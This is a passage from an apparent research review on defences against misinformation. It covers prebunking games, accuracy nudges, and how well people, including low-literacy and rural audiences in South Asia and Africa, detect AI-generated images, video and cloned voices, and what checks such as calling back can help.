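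Guo and colleagues tested a more specific defence by giving 749 American adults one of four short briefings or none. The fullest briefing described 13 groups of persuasion techniques, let people practise on three claims with feedback, and reminded them that a claim isn't necessarily false because it uses one of these techniques. Participants then rated 20 claims, 13 of them false and written by AI, on a seven-point scale.

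Across all claims, the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points with the full briefing, which could easily be chance. But the gap grew by 0.42 points on topics that people said were unfamiliar, and by only 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, with or without the reminder. Supporters would expect this pattern if techniques substitute for knowledge. It also suggests that teaching techniques might help most with people who see many unfamiliar claims, which could include many new internet users.

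The estimate for unfamiliar topics is uncertain, however, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.80 points. Only 85% of those who got a briefing on techniques finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, and those who dropped out may have found the briefing hard to follow. The briefing was also a detailed written text, which is the wrong format for people who struggle to read.

The Jordanian trial is the best evidence from a poorer country, and it was run by the World Bank rather than the researchers who developed the best-known games. The trial tested a chatbot game that taught players about emotional language, false experts and doctored documents or pictures, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The full version included both messages that used these tricks and messages that did not, while the short version included only misleading ones. Players of the full version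 became better at telling the two kinds apart, and the short version had a weaker effect. Infographics on similar techniques did not significantly improve this ability. Both versions of the game reduced players' willingness to share misleading headlines by about the same amount.

This supports the Lahore results' suggestion that people need to practise on honest messages as well as false ones. It also helps explain some disappointing results elsewhere, since *Bad News* pays little attention to true news. However, Dugas and colleagues tested people straight after the game and recruited them through Facebook adverts offering a chance to win about $100. Players also had to read the chat. Early in the trial, the team dropped a more detailed set of infographics because about half the people who got it left the study.

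An organiser who wants to use prebunking in a village could keep the parts that worked in Jordan and change the medium. A health worker or a recorded voice on an ordinary phone line could play short messages, some honest and some not, ask the listener to judge each one, and explain the answer. This requires no reading or smartphone. None of the trials described here tested a game like this, so it would need a small randomized trial, with a test that people find natural and an untrained group that the researchers contact again weeks later.

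## Accuracy nudges

A prebunking game takes at least five minutes, while an accuracy nudge takes a few seconds. In the usual version, people judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate before they look through news posts. In other versions, they say how important it is to share only accurate news, or are told that most other people think it is important. Nudges have a narrower aim than the programmes described so far, because they are meant to change what people share, and most trials don't measure belief.

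### Judging a headline and sharing it

The idea comes from a gap between what people recognise as false and what they share. Researchers measure it by asking one group whether headlines are accurate and another whether they would share them:

accuracy discernment = average accuracy rating of true headlines − average accuracy rating of false ones

sharing discernment = average willingness to share true headlines − average willingness to share false ones

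People usually do worse on the second measure. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, attribute this largely to inattention. Most people say they want to share only accurate news, but while scrolling they may be thinking about whether a post is funny, shocking or good for their side. A question about accuracy reminds them of this aim, and they then use judgement they already had.

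Accuracy nudges only work if people can already tell true from false. Blair and colleagues point out that media literacy programmes mostly assume the opposite, that people share false stories because they can't recognise them. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that a prompt will not improve sharing in a group that finds it very hard to tell true from false, or for a falsehood that most of the group believes. They advise researchers to check first how believable the test items are to similar people.

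This limit was low in rural Uttar Pradesh, where villagers believed 72% of true headlines and 62% of false ones (d′ = 0.28). Even if a nudge worked perfectly, so that they forwarded exactly the headlines they believed, they would still forward 62% of the false ones.

### The first experiments

Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues began testing accuracy nudges on Americans in September 2017, using political headlines. In March 2020 they tested 855 people with headlines about Covid-19. Among those who first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, the gap between willingness to share true and false stories was nearly three times as large as among the others. The team also sent messages about accuracy to Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two far-right sites that fact-checkers consider untrustworthy. Those users then shared better-quality news.

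Pennycook and Rand later pooled all 20 survey experiments that their group had completed by the end of 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.341 to 0.309, a drop of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines hardly moved, from 0.396 to 0.404. They also report a 72% rise in sharing discernment, the gap between the two, but that percentage is large because the gap started out tiny and grew from roughly 0.05 to 0.09.

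Pennycook and Rand pooled their own experiments, which is a weakness because the same people designed them all. But pooling their own work let them include unpublished studies and analyse every study in the same way, so the average is probably not inflated by leaving out studies that failed.

The prompts still worked for people without a college degree and for people who got every question wrong on a short test of careful reasoning. They had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. The researchers measured attention after the prompt, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomized one, but it makes sense that people who skim a survey would also skim the prompt.

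### Sixteen countries, including India

The trial of four tips mentioned earlier, reported in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023), also tested a nudge. In early 2021 the researchers recruited about 2,000 social media users in each country and showed each person ten true and ten false headlines about Covid-19. One group rated the headlines' accuracy. The other three groups said what they would share: one without any intervention, one after a nudge, and one after the tips. Indian participants could choose Hindi or English.

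In every country, people were better at judging the headlines than at choosing which to share. The nudge improved sharing on average, mainly by making people less willing to share false headlines, and its effect was about twice that of the tips. The nudge's effect varied considerably between countries and was larger in richer ones and those with more open political systems, where the gap between judging and sharing was wider. The effect of the tips did not differ significantly between countries, so the review by Blair and colleagues probably goes too far in listing them as having no effect in the poorer ones.

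Arechar and colleagues see that pattern as support for the attention theory, and report a correlation of 0.76 between a country's gap and the effect of the nudge. Part of this correlation may arise because both measures subtract sharing discernment without a nudge, the gap from accuracy discernment and the effect from sharing discernment with a nudge. If the un-nudged group in one country looked unusually careless by chance, both would rise. Their analysis of individual headlines doesn't have this problem and gives better support. The less accurate a headline seemed to raters, the more the nudge reduced sharing of it (a correlation of 0.91).

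India is a hard case for the theory because Indian participants believed the false headlines more than participants in any other country did, and more than twice as much as British participants. The estimate for India alone is also rough, with about 500 Indians in each group. The sample came from online panels, and in some countries its members had much more schooling than the population. Arechar and colleagues found no sign that education changed the effect, but this is little evidence about people who never went to school, who rarely join survey panels.

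### Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024), in *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested a nudge alongside the ten tips described earlier. They questioned people through an automated chat in Messenger. In a first round, 4,761 people received one of 40 combinations of messages and labels. An algorithm increasingly assigned new participants to the combinations that had worked best for similar people. The researchers then tested the most promising combinations on 10,531 new people, who each saw two true and two false posts about Covid-19 and said whether they would share them publicly or privately.

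The trial's main score counted a shared falsehood as twice as bad as a shared true post was good:

Y = −M + 0.5 × T

M is the number of times a person agreed to share a false post, and T is the same for true posts. The nudge raised the average from −0.403 to −0.337, though chance might explain the gain (p = 0.038). The table gives a measure that is easier to interpret, the proportion of posts people would share under each message or label, calculated from the control group's average and the estimated effects.

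| What people saw | Would share false posts | Would share true posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy nudge | 44.3% | 68.7% |
| Facebook's ten tips | 44.6% | 68.4% |
| Fact-check labels on false posts | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Related articles beside false posts | 47.4% | 66.9% |

Only the nudge reduced false sharing by a statistically significant amount, though the tips did almost as well. When the earlier formulas are applied to sharing instead of belief, d′ rises from 0.55 to 0.63 and c barely changes, so people became better at choosing true posts over false ones rather than just sharing less of everything. But the gain is small, with a person sharing about 22 of 50 false posts instead of 23.

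The nudge seemed to work a little better on public posts than on private messages, where false sharing fell by 1.8 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that a reminder about accuracy may make people worry about their reputation, which matters more when everybody can see the post. If so, the effect would be weaker in a family chat. The difference between the two channels is too small to show whether this explanation is right.

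They also used the first round to predict who would do better with the tips than with the nudge. These people made up about a fifth of the sample and were, on average, less digitally literate, slightly older and more likely to be women. They were willing to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips, clearly fewer than the 55.5% after the nudge. One would expect this if people with less skill need to learn something before attention can help them.

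The size of this group is much less certain. A January 2023 draft of *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* used the same method and assigned 60% of people to the tips.

### On live platforms

Survey participants say what they would share, and may answer more responsibly than they act. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured actual sharing. They showed randomly chosen users adverts reminding them to think about accuracy, in one trial with 33 million people on Facebook and another with 75,763 on Twitter.

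On Facebook, users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial were 2.6% less likely to share it in the hour after seeing an advert. This reduction is relative, so if 100 out of every 1,000 such users would otherwise have shared something false in that hour, about 97 would do so after the advert. On Twitter, users saw three adverts a day for more than a week. The newsletter article *What we know about reducing misinformation* reports a reduction in resharing of about 6%.

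These are the best estimates of what a platform could expect, because the users were going about their normal business. Lin and colleagues say the effects are similar to those of ordinary digital advertising. A 2.6% reduction at almost no cost may be well worth having for a company with a billion users, but a charity trying to protect one district would hardly notice it. Neither trial is evidence about private chats, and Facebook users who share misinformation in public may differ from villagers who forward a relative's voice note.

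### Disputes about replication

A team led by Roozenbeek repeated the March 2020 experiment. At first they found no effect, and after collecting more data they found a small one that seemed to wear off after people had rated several headlines. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, calls the replication record "somewhat mixed" and cites a study in which nudges had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. Roozenbeek and van der Linden both co-wrote the statement, and they favour inoculation, just as Pennycook and Rand favour nudges.

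The two sides first disagreed about whether nudges mainly affect the sharing of true or false headlines. In the original Covid-19 experiment, the gain came mostly from people sharing more true headlines, whereas Roozenbeek's team found that people shared slightly fewer false ones and no more true ones. The pooled analysis and the results from Kenya and Nigeria support the team's finding on this point.

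Pennycook and Rand replied to concerns about fading with data from eight experiments in which people saw 20 to 30 headlines. The effect was somewhat larger for the first four headlines (0.065 on the 0 to 1 scale) and then held steady at about 0.045. This is good evidence that the effect lasts through a survey of a few minutes. The Twitter experiment suggests that one message can work for about a day. Longer effects from a single nudge remain unproven, and the Facebook measurement covered only an hour.

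The pooled analysis partly supports the defenders on politics. In the more representative samples, the nudge worked about as well for conservatives as for liberals. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, it worked less well for Republicans but still helped them. All the participants were American, so the results don't show how party loyalty would affect the nudge in a place like Gaya.

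In 2021, researchers working with UNICEF tried to repeat the experiment with 703 Indians, who averaged 16 years of schooling and took the survey in English. On a six-point scale, willingness to share false Covid-19 headlines fell from 3.45 to 3.28, and willingness to share true ones fell from 4.14 to 4.03. The second drop could be chance, but it is two thirds the size of the first, so the nudge may mostly have made people more reluctant to share anything. The same team found no significant effect among 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan.

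The evidence supports a small effect that appears in most large samples but often disappears in samples of several hundred. It is strongest among attentive people in rich countries. Stronger nudges may help, since combinations of prompts were roughly twice as effective in the pooled analysis as asking people to rate a single headline, though the two were tested in different experiments. But van der Linden and colleagues warn that nudges seem to lose their effect as people see them more often. So a few prompts in one sitting may add up, while people may start to ignore a prompt they see every day for a year.

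### A nudge for someone who cannot read it

Almost all of these nudges were text on a screen. The closest to a spoken version was a 30-second video reminding people to think about accuracy before sharing, which Pennycook and Rand's group included in two surveys of about 2,000 Americans each. The pooled analysis does not report the video's effect separately. Prompts that did not involve rating a headline worked about as well as those that did, but the video was the only one of those several prompts that was not written. In Kenya and Nigeria, the researchers' rule for matching people to messages would have assigned a video to almost nobody.

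A spoken nudge would be easy to make. A recorded voice could ask, "Do you think this is true?" in any language, and answering takes no schooling. Getting the question to people at the right moment is harder. If the effect lasts for an hour or a day, a nudge at a health worker's monthly visit will have worn off before nearly all the messages that matter arrive. A daily recorded call would cover more of them, but people would probably soon stop answering.

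The natural place for the question is inside the chat app, just before someone sends a message. None of the trials described here tested this in WhatsApp, where people mostly receive messages from those they know and there is no public feed in which to place a reminder. Because the nudge is the same for every message, an app could play a short spoken question when somebody taps "forward" without the company knowing what the message contains. It is therefore one of the few defences that would fit an encrypted private chat. WhatsApp would have to agree to add it, and to test whether people listen or tap past it.

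Accuracy nudges may still fail if people cannot recognise a false message when they stop to judge it. Arechar and colleagues used headlines, not voice notes from relatives, and chose claims that were clearly true or false. Somebody who trusts the cousin who sent a recording may judge it true and forward it in good faith. A pilot could check for this cheaply by playing messages to people in the target group and asking half whether each is true and the other half whether they would pass it on. If both groups are about equally bad at separating true messages from false ones, a nudge would have little to improve, and the money should go to teaching.

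### Recordings made by AI

The missing skill is a more general problem with synthetic media. If listeners can't tell cloned voices from genuine ones, as in the earlier example, a nudge might lead them to forward fewer recordings of both kinds. In *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024), an experiment with 525 people, a nudge reduced willingness to share a fake headline but made no significant difference for a deepfake video.

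Accuracy nudges are meant to reduce forwarding, but some of the most damaging recordings do harm without being forwarded. A scammer who clones a nephew's voice to ask for money only needs to convince the family to pay. A bank could ask customers to stop and think before a transfer, but that would be a different intervention, and the trials on sharing provide little evidence about whether it would work.

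An accuracy nudge can still help when the listener finds the claim hard to believe. Suppose a clone of a doctor's voice recommends an exorcist for a snake bite. A listener who knows better may forward the recording because the doctor is famous, and a nudge could stop them. But more than half of the untrained pupils in Bihar believed that exorcism treats snake bites, so the recording would sound both authentic and correct to them. Pennycook and Rand expect a prompt to make people more willing to share headlines that are obviously true. By the same logic, it could make these pupils more willing to share the recording.

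## How well people can recognise AI-generated audio and video

Prompting people to think about accuracy helps only if they then notice something wrong. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 pooled analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. On average, participants told real from AI-generated material correctly 55.5% of the time, and 62% of the time for audio. Guessing would have given about 50%. Those studies tested older software, so the figures are mostly out of date. In tests from 2025 and 2026, people still spotted most AI portraits but did only moderately well on video and cloned voices. None of these tests measured how well people with low literacy or low digital literacy do.

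### Images

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 portraits each, one at a time. Some were real photographs, and the rest were made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants judged 85.2% correctly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a later analysis of the data, found that they were about equally accurate on real and AI portraits, but less accurate on portraits from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%) than on those from Imagen 3 (88.9%).

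Faces made by newer software are sometimes easier to recognise as fake. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 English-speaking adults, each on real photographs and faces from one of five generators. Before any training, participants judging one image at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020), 75% to 82% with GPT-5, and 88% to 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers think viewers immediately notice that the newer faces look too polished, while few people look for the small faults left by the older software, such as mismatched earrings.

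A forger can avoid the polished look by making many pictures and keeping the best. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) took a similar approach, carefully selecting Midjourney pictures for a set of 120 difficult images, whereas Guo, Jia and colleagues had used whatever the software produced. Pavão's 165 participants got only 54% right. The subject of a picture matters too. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an earlier study with everyday subjects, such as landscapes and interiors, in which more advanced generators did make detection much harder.

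### Video

Videos from the newest generators fool people more often than older deepfakes do. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking in public to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Half of the 30 clips in each session were fake. Viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two existing collections, which mainly contain swapped faces and faces animated to match speech. They caught only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent generators, which create the whole scene.

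The viewers caught 52.6% of the fake videos and wrongly called 24% of the real ones fake. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. They therefore did better than the researchers' phrase "near chance" suggests, since chance would be 50% only for people who call half of all videos fake.

Viewers' ability to recognise AI-generated video varied widely by generator. They recognised 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 75.2% from Wan 2.6 and 47.5% from Google's Veo 3.1, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a single frame of a real video. Each rate comes from only about 100 answers and could be off by about ten points, but the gaps between LTX 2.3, Veo 3.1 and the other two generators are much larger than that. Teaching people to spot one generator's faults may therefore do little to help them recognise another's videos.

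Clips from an earlier version of the LTX software were much easier to recognise as AI-generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production on 36 silent clips, half of them real. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that LTX Video made from still images, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from written descriptions. Viewers also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI-generated ones. The comparison with the 2026 result is rough because the study used only six clips of each type, and they showed films, history and nature instead of people giving speeches.

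In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults who roughly matched the country's population in age, sex and race. Each person watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, nine real and nine generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and judged whether each was real. People got 62.5% right and did about equally well on real and fake videos.

Misjudging videos of emergencies is more worrying, because people may have to act on what they see. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers recognised 60.3% of generated clips but called 22.8% of the real ones generated. A villager who mistook a genuine flood video for a generated one might ignore a warning.

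Some results look much better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of deepfakes and recognised 79% of real videos, though each person judged only four videos. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people reached an AUC (the chance of rating a real video above a fake one) of 93%. But the researchers averaged several people's ratings of each video before calculating the AUC. Averaging partly cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical person judging alone could do much worse.

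### Cloned voices

Voice clones are probably the most relevant fakes for people who read little and get their news from voice notes and calls. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, then ran two experiments.

In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They typically said this about two real people with similar voices only about 11% of the time, so they were not just giving that answer to every pair.

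In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners did better with longer clips, but the clips averaged only about five seconds.

Müller and Choong tested people on many more voice generators, 138 in all, through a public online game in English. The 1,768 players judged real and fake recordings and saw the right answer after every round. They caught 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to use. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells one of these services, but the 61.3% figure is close to the one for the ElevenLabs clones.

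A similar game in 2021 had 472 players and used 13 older generators. Players caught about the same share of fakes in both games (72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in the later one), but the share of real recordings they recognised fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the signs of a fake.

The formulas from earlier suggest that players also got worse at telling real recordings from fake ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, fell from 1.21 to 0.92. If they had only become stricter, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in the later game. Part of the fall may be because the two games did not use the same real recordings, but more convincing fakes are a likely cause.

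Other results range from fair to very poor. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which listeners were right about 73% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not tell AI voices from real ones under some conditions, and tended to label clones as human. The worst result comes from a harder task in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), where 47 people marked the artificial parts of recordings and did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. But they rated the sound quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they may have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

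The table compares the main studies using d′, calculated from the overall percentages. "Believed" means people took the item for genuine.

| Study and material | Genuine items believed | Fakes believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim: portraits | 85.7% | 15.3% | 2.09 |
| Shykula and colleagues: faces swapped or animated by older methods (CelebDF++ collection) | 75.5% | 25.5% | 1.35 |
| Müller and Choong: voices, 2021 game | 72.7% | 27.1% | 1.21 |
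| Müller and Choong: voices, 2026 study | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 |
| Shykula and colleagues: speakers, seven recent video generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 0.77 |
| Barrington and colleagues: ElevenLabs clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 |
| Xue and colleagues: everyday scenes on video | 63.5% | 38.5% | 0.64 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: film, history and nature on video | 64% | 43% | 0.53 |

A d′ of around 0.7 gives little protection when fakes are rare. If 50 of every 1,000 recordings were clones and people judged them as Barrington's listeners did, they would correctly suspect about 30 clones but also wrongly suspect about 310 genuine recordings. Only about one in eleven of the suspected recordings would be a clone.

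### Why test scores and everyday judgement differ

Few people would doubt a third of their relatives' voice notes. Participants in tests are more suspicious because they know that some items are fake, often half of them. If Barrington's listeners kept the same skill in daily life but doubted only 5% of genuine recordings, they would catch about 18% of clones by the d′ formula, down from 61%. This calculation is rough, but the drop would be large under most reasonable assumptions.

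Test conditions also make flaws easier to find. Participants concentrate on one item at a time and can often replay it; Shykula and colleagues allowed ten viewings. Daily life is less favourable:

- **Small screens.** In Kim and Kim's test, people on phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than people on computers. They had chosen their own device, so the screen may not explain the whole gap. But some flaws are simply too small to see. Guo, Jia and colleagues found odd skin patterns in one generator's faces that were hard to see until they enlarged the picture.
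- **Poor sound and compression.** Messaging apps compress recordings, and phone lines carry less detail than the clips in most tests. Both can hide the faint noises that give a clone away.
- **Divided attention.** Somebody who hears a voice note while cooking is probably not listening for signs of AI.

In other ways, tests make the task too hard. The clips are short, and the videos used by Shykula, Xue, Sarfraz and their colleagues had no sound, so viewers couldn't notice a mismatch between voice and lips. Researchers also tend to choose convincing fakes and remove obvious clues. For example, Shykula and colleagues made sure their commercial clips had no visible watermarks.

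Tests also remove the context, which is often the best clue. Outside a test, a listener can ask why a minister would announce a policy in a voice note, or ring a nephew to check whether he had an accident. They can also ask other people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes a Reddit forum where users work out together whether something is AI-generated. Villagers could do the same in person, though those who all trust the same sender may all make the same mistake.

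A fraudster can also use context to deceive. A frightened parent who hears a child crying for help may not think about the quality of the voice at all. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) noted that most voice tests use neutral sentences, so it put real and synthetic voices into realistic scam calls. Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the listeners' mood, the instructions and what they told listeners about a recording's origin, but none of these made a clear overall difference to detection. With only 47 listeners, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

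No trial has measured the combined effect of these influences in daily life. Tests probably overestimate how well people detect a relative's cloned voice asking for money over a bad line, and underestimate how well they detect a deepfake of a famous politician saying something absurd.

### What people with little schooling or online experience judge by

No study has measured how well people with low literacy or low digital literacy detect AI-generated voices or video. The nearest evidence is indirect and conflicting. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's portrait test, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. People who said they often came across AI did better. This suggests that older people who are new to the internet would struggle.

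In Müller and Choong's voice game, people who rated their computer skills as poor did about as well as everyone except self-described experts, but even these novices had found and played an online game in English. Language may also matter. Native English speakers had no significant advantage in the game, but *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people were better at detecting clones in their own language. Villagers might easily catch a clone that speaks their dialect badly, but these studies did not test that.

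The closest thing to a detection test is an interview study, *It Matches My Worldview* (2022). In 2021, Shahid, Kamath and colleagues sent four ten-second Hindi videos over WhatsApp to 36 social media users in Indian cities and villages. Three were deepfakes, of the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar, an actor and a newsreader, and the fourth was a real clip of the actor Shah Rukh Khan. About a third of the participants thought all four were real, and nearly a quarter thought the real one was fake. Only one person classified all four correctly, compared with the two or three expected from random guessing.

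These results are not a reliable detection rate, because the study was small and used only four videos, all from 2021. Nor were the participants typical of people with little schooling. Most had a degree according to the study's own table, though its text puts about half of the rural participants at under 12 years of school. It is safer to use the interviews as evidence of how people judge videos:

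- **Whether it fits what they believe.** Some participants paid more attention to whether a video matched their views than to whether it was genuine. One rural teacher would share a video that did, even a fake one: "If I like it, then I will share it."
- **Who sent it.** Some thought they could never receive a fake because only family and friends had their number.
- **What the speaker says and how.** Many listened to the voice and the message and ignored the picture.
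- **What a trusted person thinks.** Three women showed suspicious videos to a husband or brother with more online experience. None of the rural participants used online resources to check a video.

More than three quarters of participants had not heard of deepfakes. Some rural participants didn't know that anybody could alter a video, and many of the newest users saw video as a "window of reality". Many rural participants blamed frozen pictures, blurring and mismatched sound on a poor connection. That explanation is sensible where connections are often poor, so a lesson about visual glitches would have to overcome it.

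Sohail and colleagues held design workshops with ten low-income Pakistani adults. Two participants immediately spotted an AI-generated video because the voice did not match the lips, but others believed an invented post about a politician because it fitted their idea of that person's character. All 12 posts in the workshops were false, so the workshops can't show whether participants could tell true posts from false ones.

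Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) played true and false news to people with low digital literacy, using audio deepfakes of public figures. They randomly varied the speaker and the story, and measured how accurate people thought the news was (LUMS, *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan*, 2026). The project summary gives no results. The design can show whether a famous voice makes a false story more believable, but not whether listeners can tell a clone from the real speaker, because every recording was a deepfake.

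A small pilot could supply the missing figure for how often low-literacy listeners recognise cloned voices. Organisers could clone the voices of a few well-known local people, with their consent, and play real and cloned recordings in the local language on an ordinary phone. They would first ask what listeners make of each recording, without mentioning AI, and only then ask which ones are fake. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much being told that some recordings are fake affects listeners' judgement.

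Asking people how well they spot fakes is no substitute for testing them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wasi, Priti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 people in Bangladesh about deepfakes in "low-tech environments". About 16% had low confidence in their ability to detect deepfakes, and another 4% had none. The survey did not test detection, 90% of respondents were students, and only one lived in a rural area.

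Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, even among people used to technology. In Xue and colleagues' video test, the weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found that the confidence of 110 people exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Even if villagers reported high confidence in a survey, their accuracy would still need to be tested.

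### Genuine recordings that people take for fakes

Deepfakes also give people a reason to dismiss real recordings. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied both believing fakes and dismissing real recordings in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023.

The first case was a fake recording from March 2024, in which the army chief appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Mohamed examined 106 of the most-liked replies to a post on X that presented it as real. Of these replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. This distrust is weak evidence that people recognised the audio as AI-generated, because only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified had to do with AI. The largest group, 37%, concerned the person who had posted it. Some people accepted the recording as real and argued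 that the order was justified.

In the second case, a politician dismissed a genuine leaked recording as AI-generated. Of 105 popular replies, 91.4% expressed distrust of that claim and 1.9% accepted it. Many argued that the conversation, with several people talking over each other, was too complex for AI to have made. They were right, but that argument gets weaker as the software improves. Others pointed to the politician's bad reputation.

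These replies come from people who write on X, so they are weak evidence about Sudanese people who don't use it or cannot write. Popular replies also tend to reflect the political views of the account's followers. Still, the pattern matches the Indian interviews, where people also judged a video by its sender and by whether it suited their views. Judging this way can work when the fake comes from a distrusted source, as it did here, but it would probably fail against a fake that came from a trusted relative and supported the listener's own side.

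A survey by the Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports, which Mohamed cites, measured doubt about videos of the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and that any later videos of him were fake. Among 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest rejected it or were unsure.

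## Training people to spot or check AI-generated media

Few people in the tests described so far had any training on synthetic media. Training could improve their results by teaching them to notice flaws in a recording or to check it against something outside it. Researchers have mostly tested lessons on flaws, using still pictures and well-educated adults in rich countries. Outside checks look more useful against cloned voices, but there is hardly any evidence on whether people learn to use them.

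### Which taught skills still work

The courses in Gaya, Lahore and Bihar mainly prepared people for false claims and for real photographs with false captions. The table shows how well the skills they taught work against AI-generated media, and includes two other skills that are useful against fraud.

| Skill | Against synthetic media | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | Can find the original footage behind a swapped face, but finds no original if AI made the whole scene. Does not work on voices | Smartphone, internet, some reading |
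| Looking or listening for flaws | Catches careless fakes. Flaws differ between generators and can disappear as software improves | Clear picture or sound, recent examples |
| Fact-checking site | Helps only after somebody has checked the item | Internet, usually reading |
| Judging by the source | Fails when the fake copies a trusted face or voice | Knowledge of who is reliable |
| Judging the claim | Exposes an absurd claim, whoever seems to make it. Does not help with a plausible one | Knowledge of the subject |
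| Noticing pressure to act fast | Works however good the fake is, but real emergencies are urgent too | Practice |
| Calling the person back on a known number | Works however good the fake is, if the person answers | A phone and a saved number |

Reverse image search works when a fake reuses older images or footage. Asia News Network's *AI deepfakes* describes how a journalist at the Pakistani newspaper Dawn checked a deepfake of Benazir Shah, another journalist, by running screenshots through Google Lens. The search led to the source footage, which showed that the body was someone else's. But when AI generates a whole scene, there is no original to find. An empty search result proves little, because a new, genuine photograph has no earlier copy either.

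*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which searching online to check false stories could make people more likely to believe them.

Fact-checking takes time, particularly in languages that the software handles badly. Most verification software works best in English, so Pakistani fact-checkers still do much of the work by hand, according to Mazhar's *When Reality is Manufactured*. A fact-checking site is also unlikely to cover a cloned-voice call to a single family.

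The Lahore lesson taught people to be wary of a missing or unreliable source. A cloned voice can pass that check because it seems to come directly from the person it imitates. Learners therefore need to ask who sent a recording and where that person got it, as well as who seems to be speaking.

Calling back avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the voice. The listener hangs up, dials a number saved before the call, and asks whether the request was real. Better cloning software does not weaken this check. In the tests by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who knew that some voices were fake still took 39% of the clones for real, so people who call back only when a voice sounds odd would miss many clones. A rule to call back whenever anyone asks for money or a security code doesn't depend on noticing anything odd.

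The rule can fail if the nephew doesn't answer or the fraudster claims to be using a new phone because the old one broke, and a woman who shares her husband's phone may be unable to ring anyone. No trial described here tested whether frightened people remember to call back. The rule also doesn't help with a politician's voice note, where the nearest equivalent is to ask someone local who would know, such as the health worker in the Bihar lessons.

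Organisations can use outside checks too. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge. Kamali and colleagues report that the false alarm delayed 32 trains. That was a modest disruption, and the inspection meant Network Rail did not have to guess whether the picture was real.

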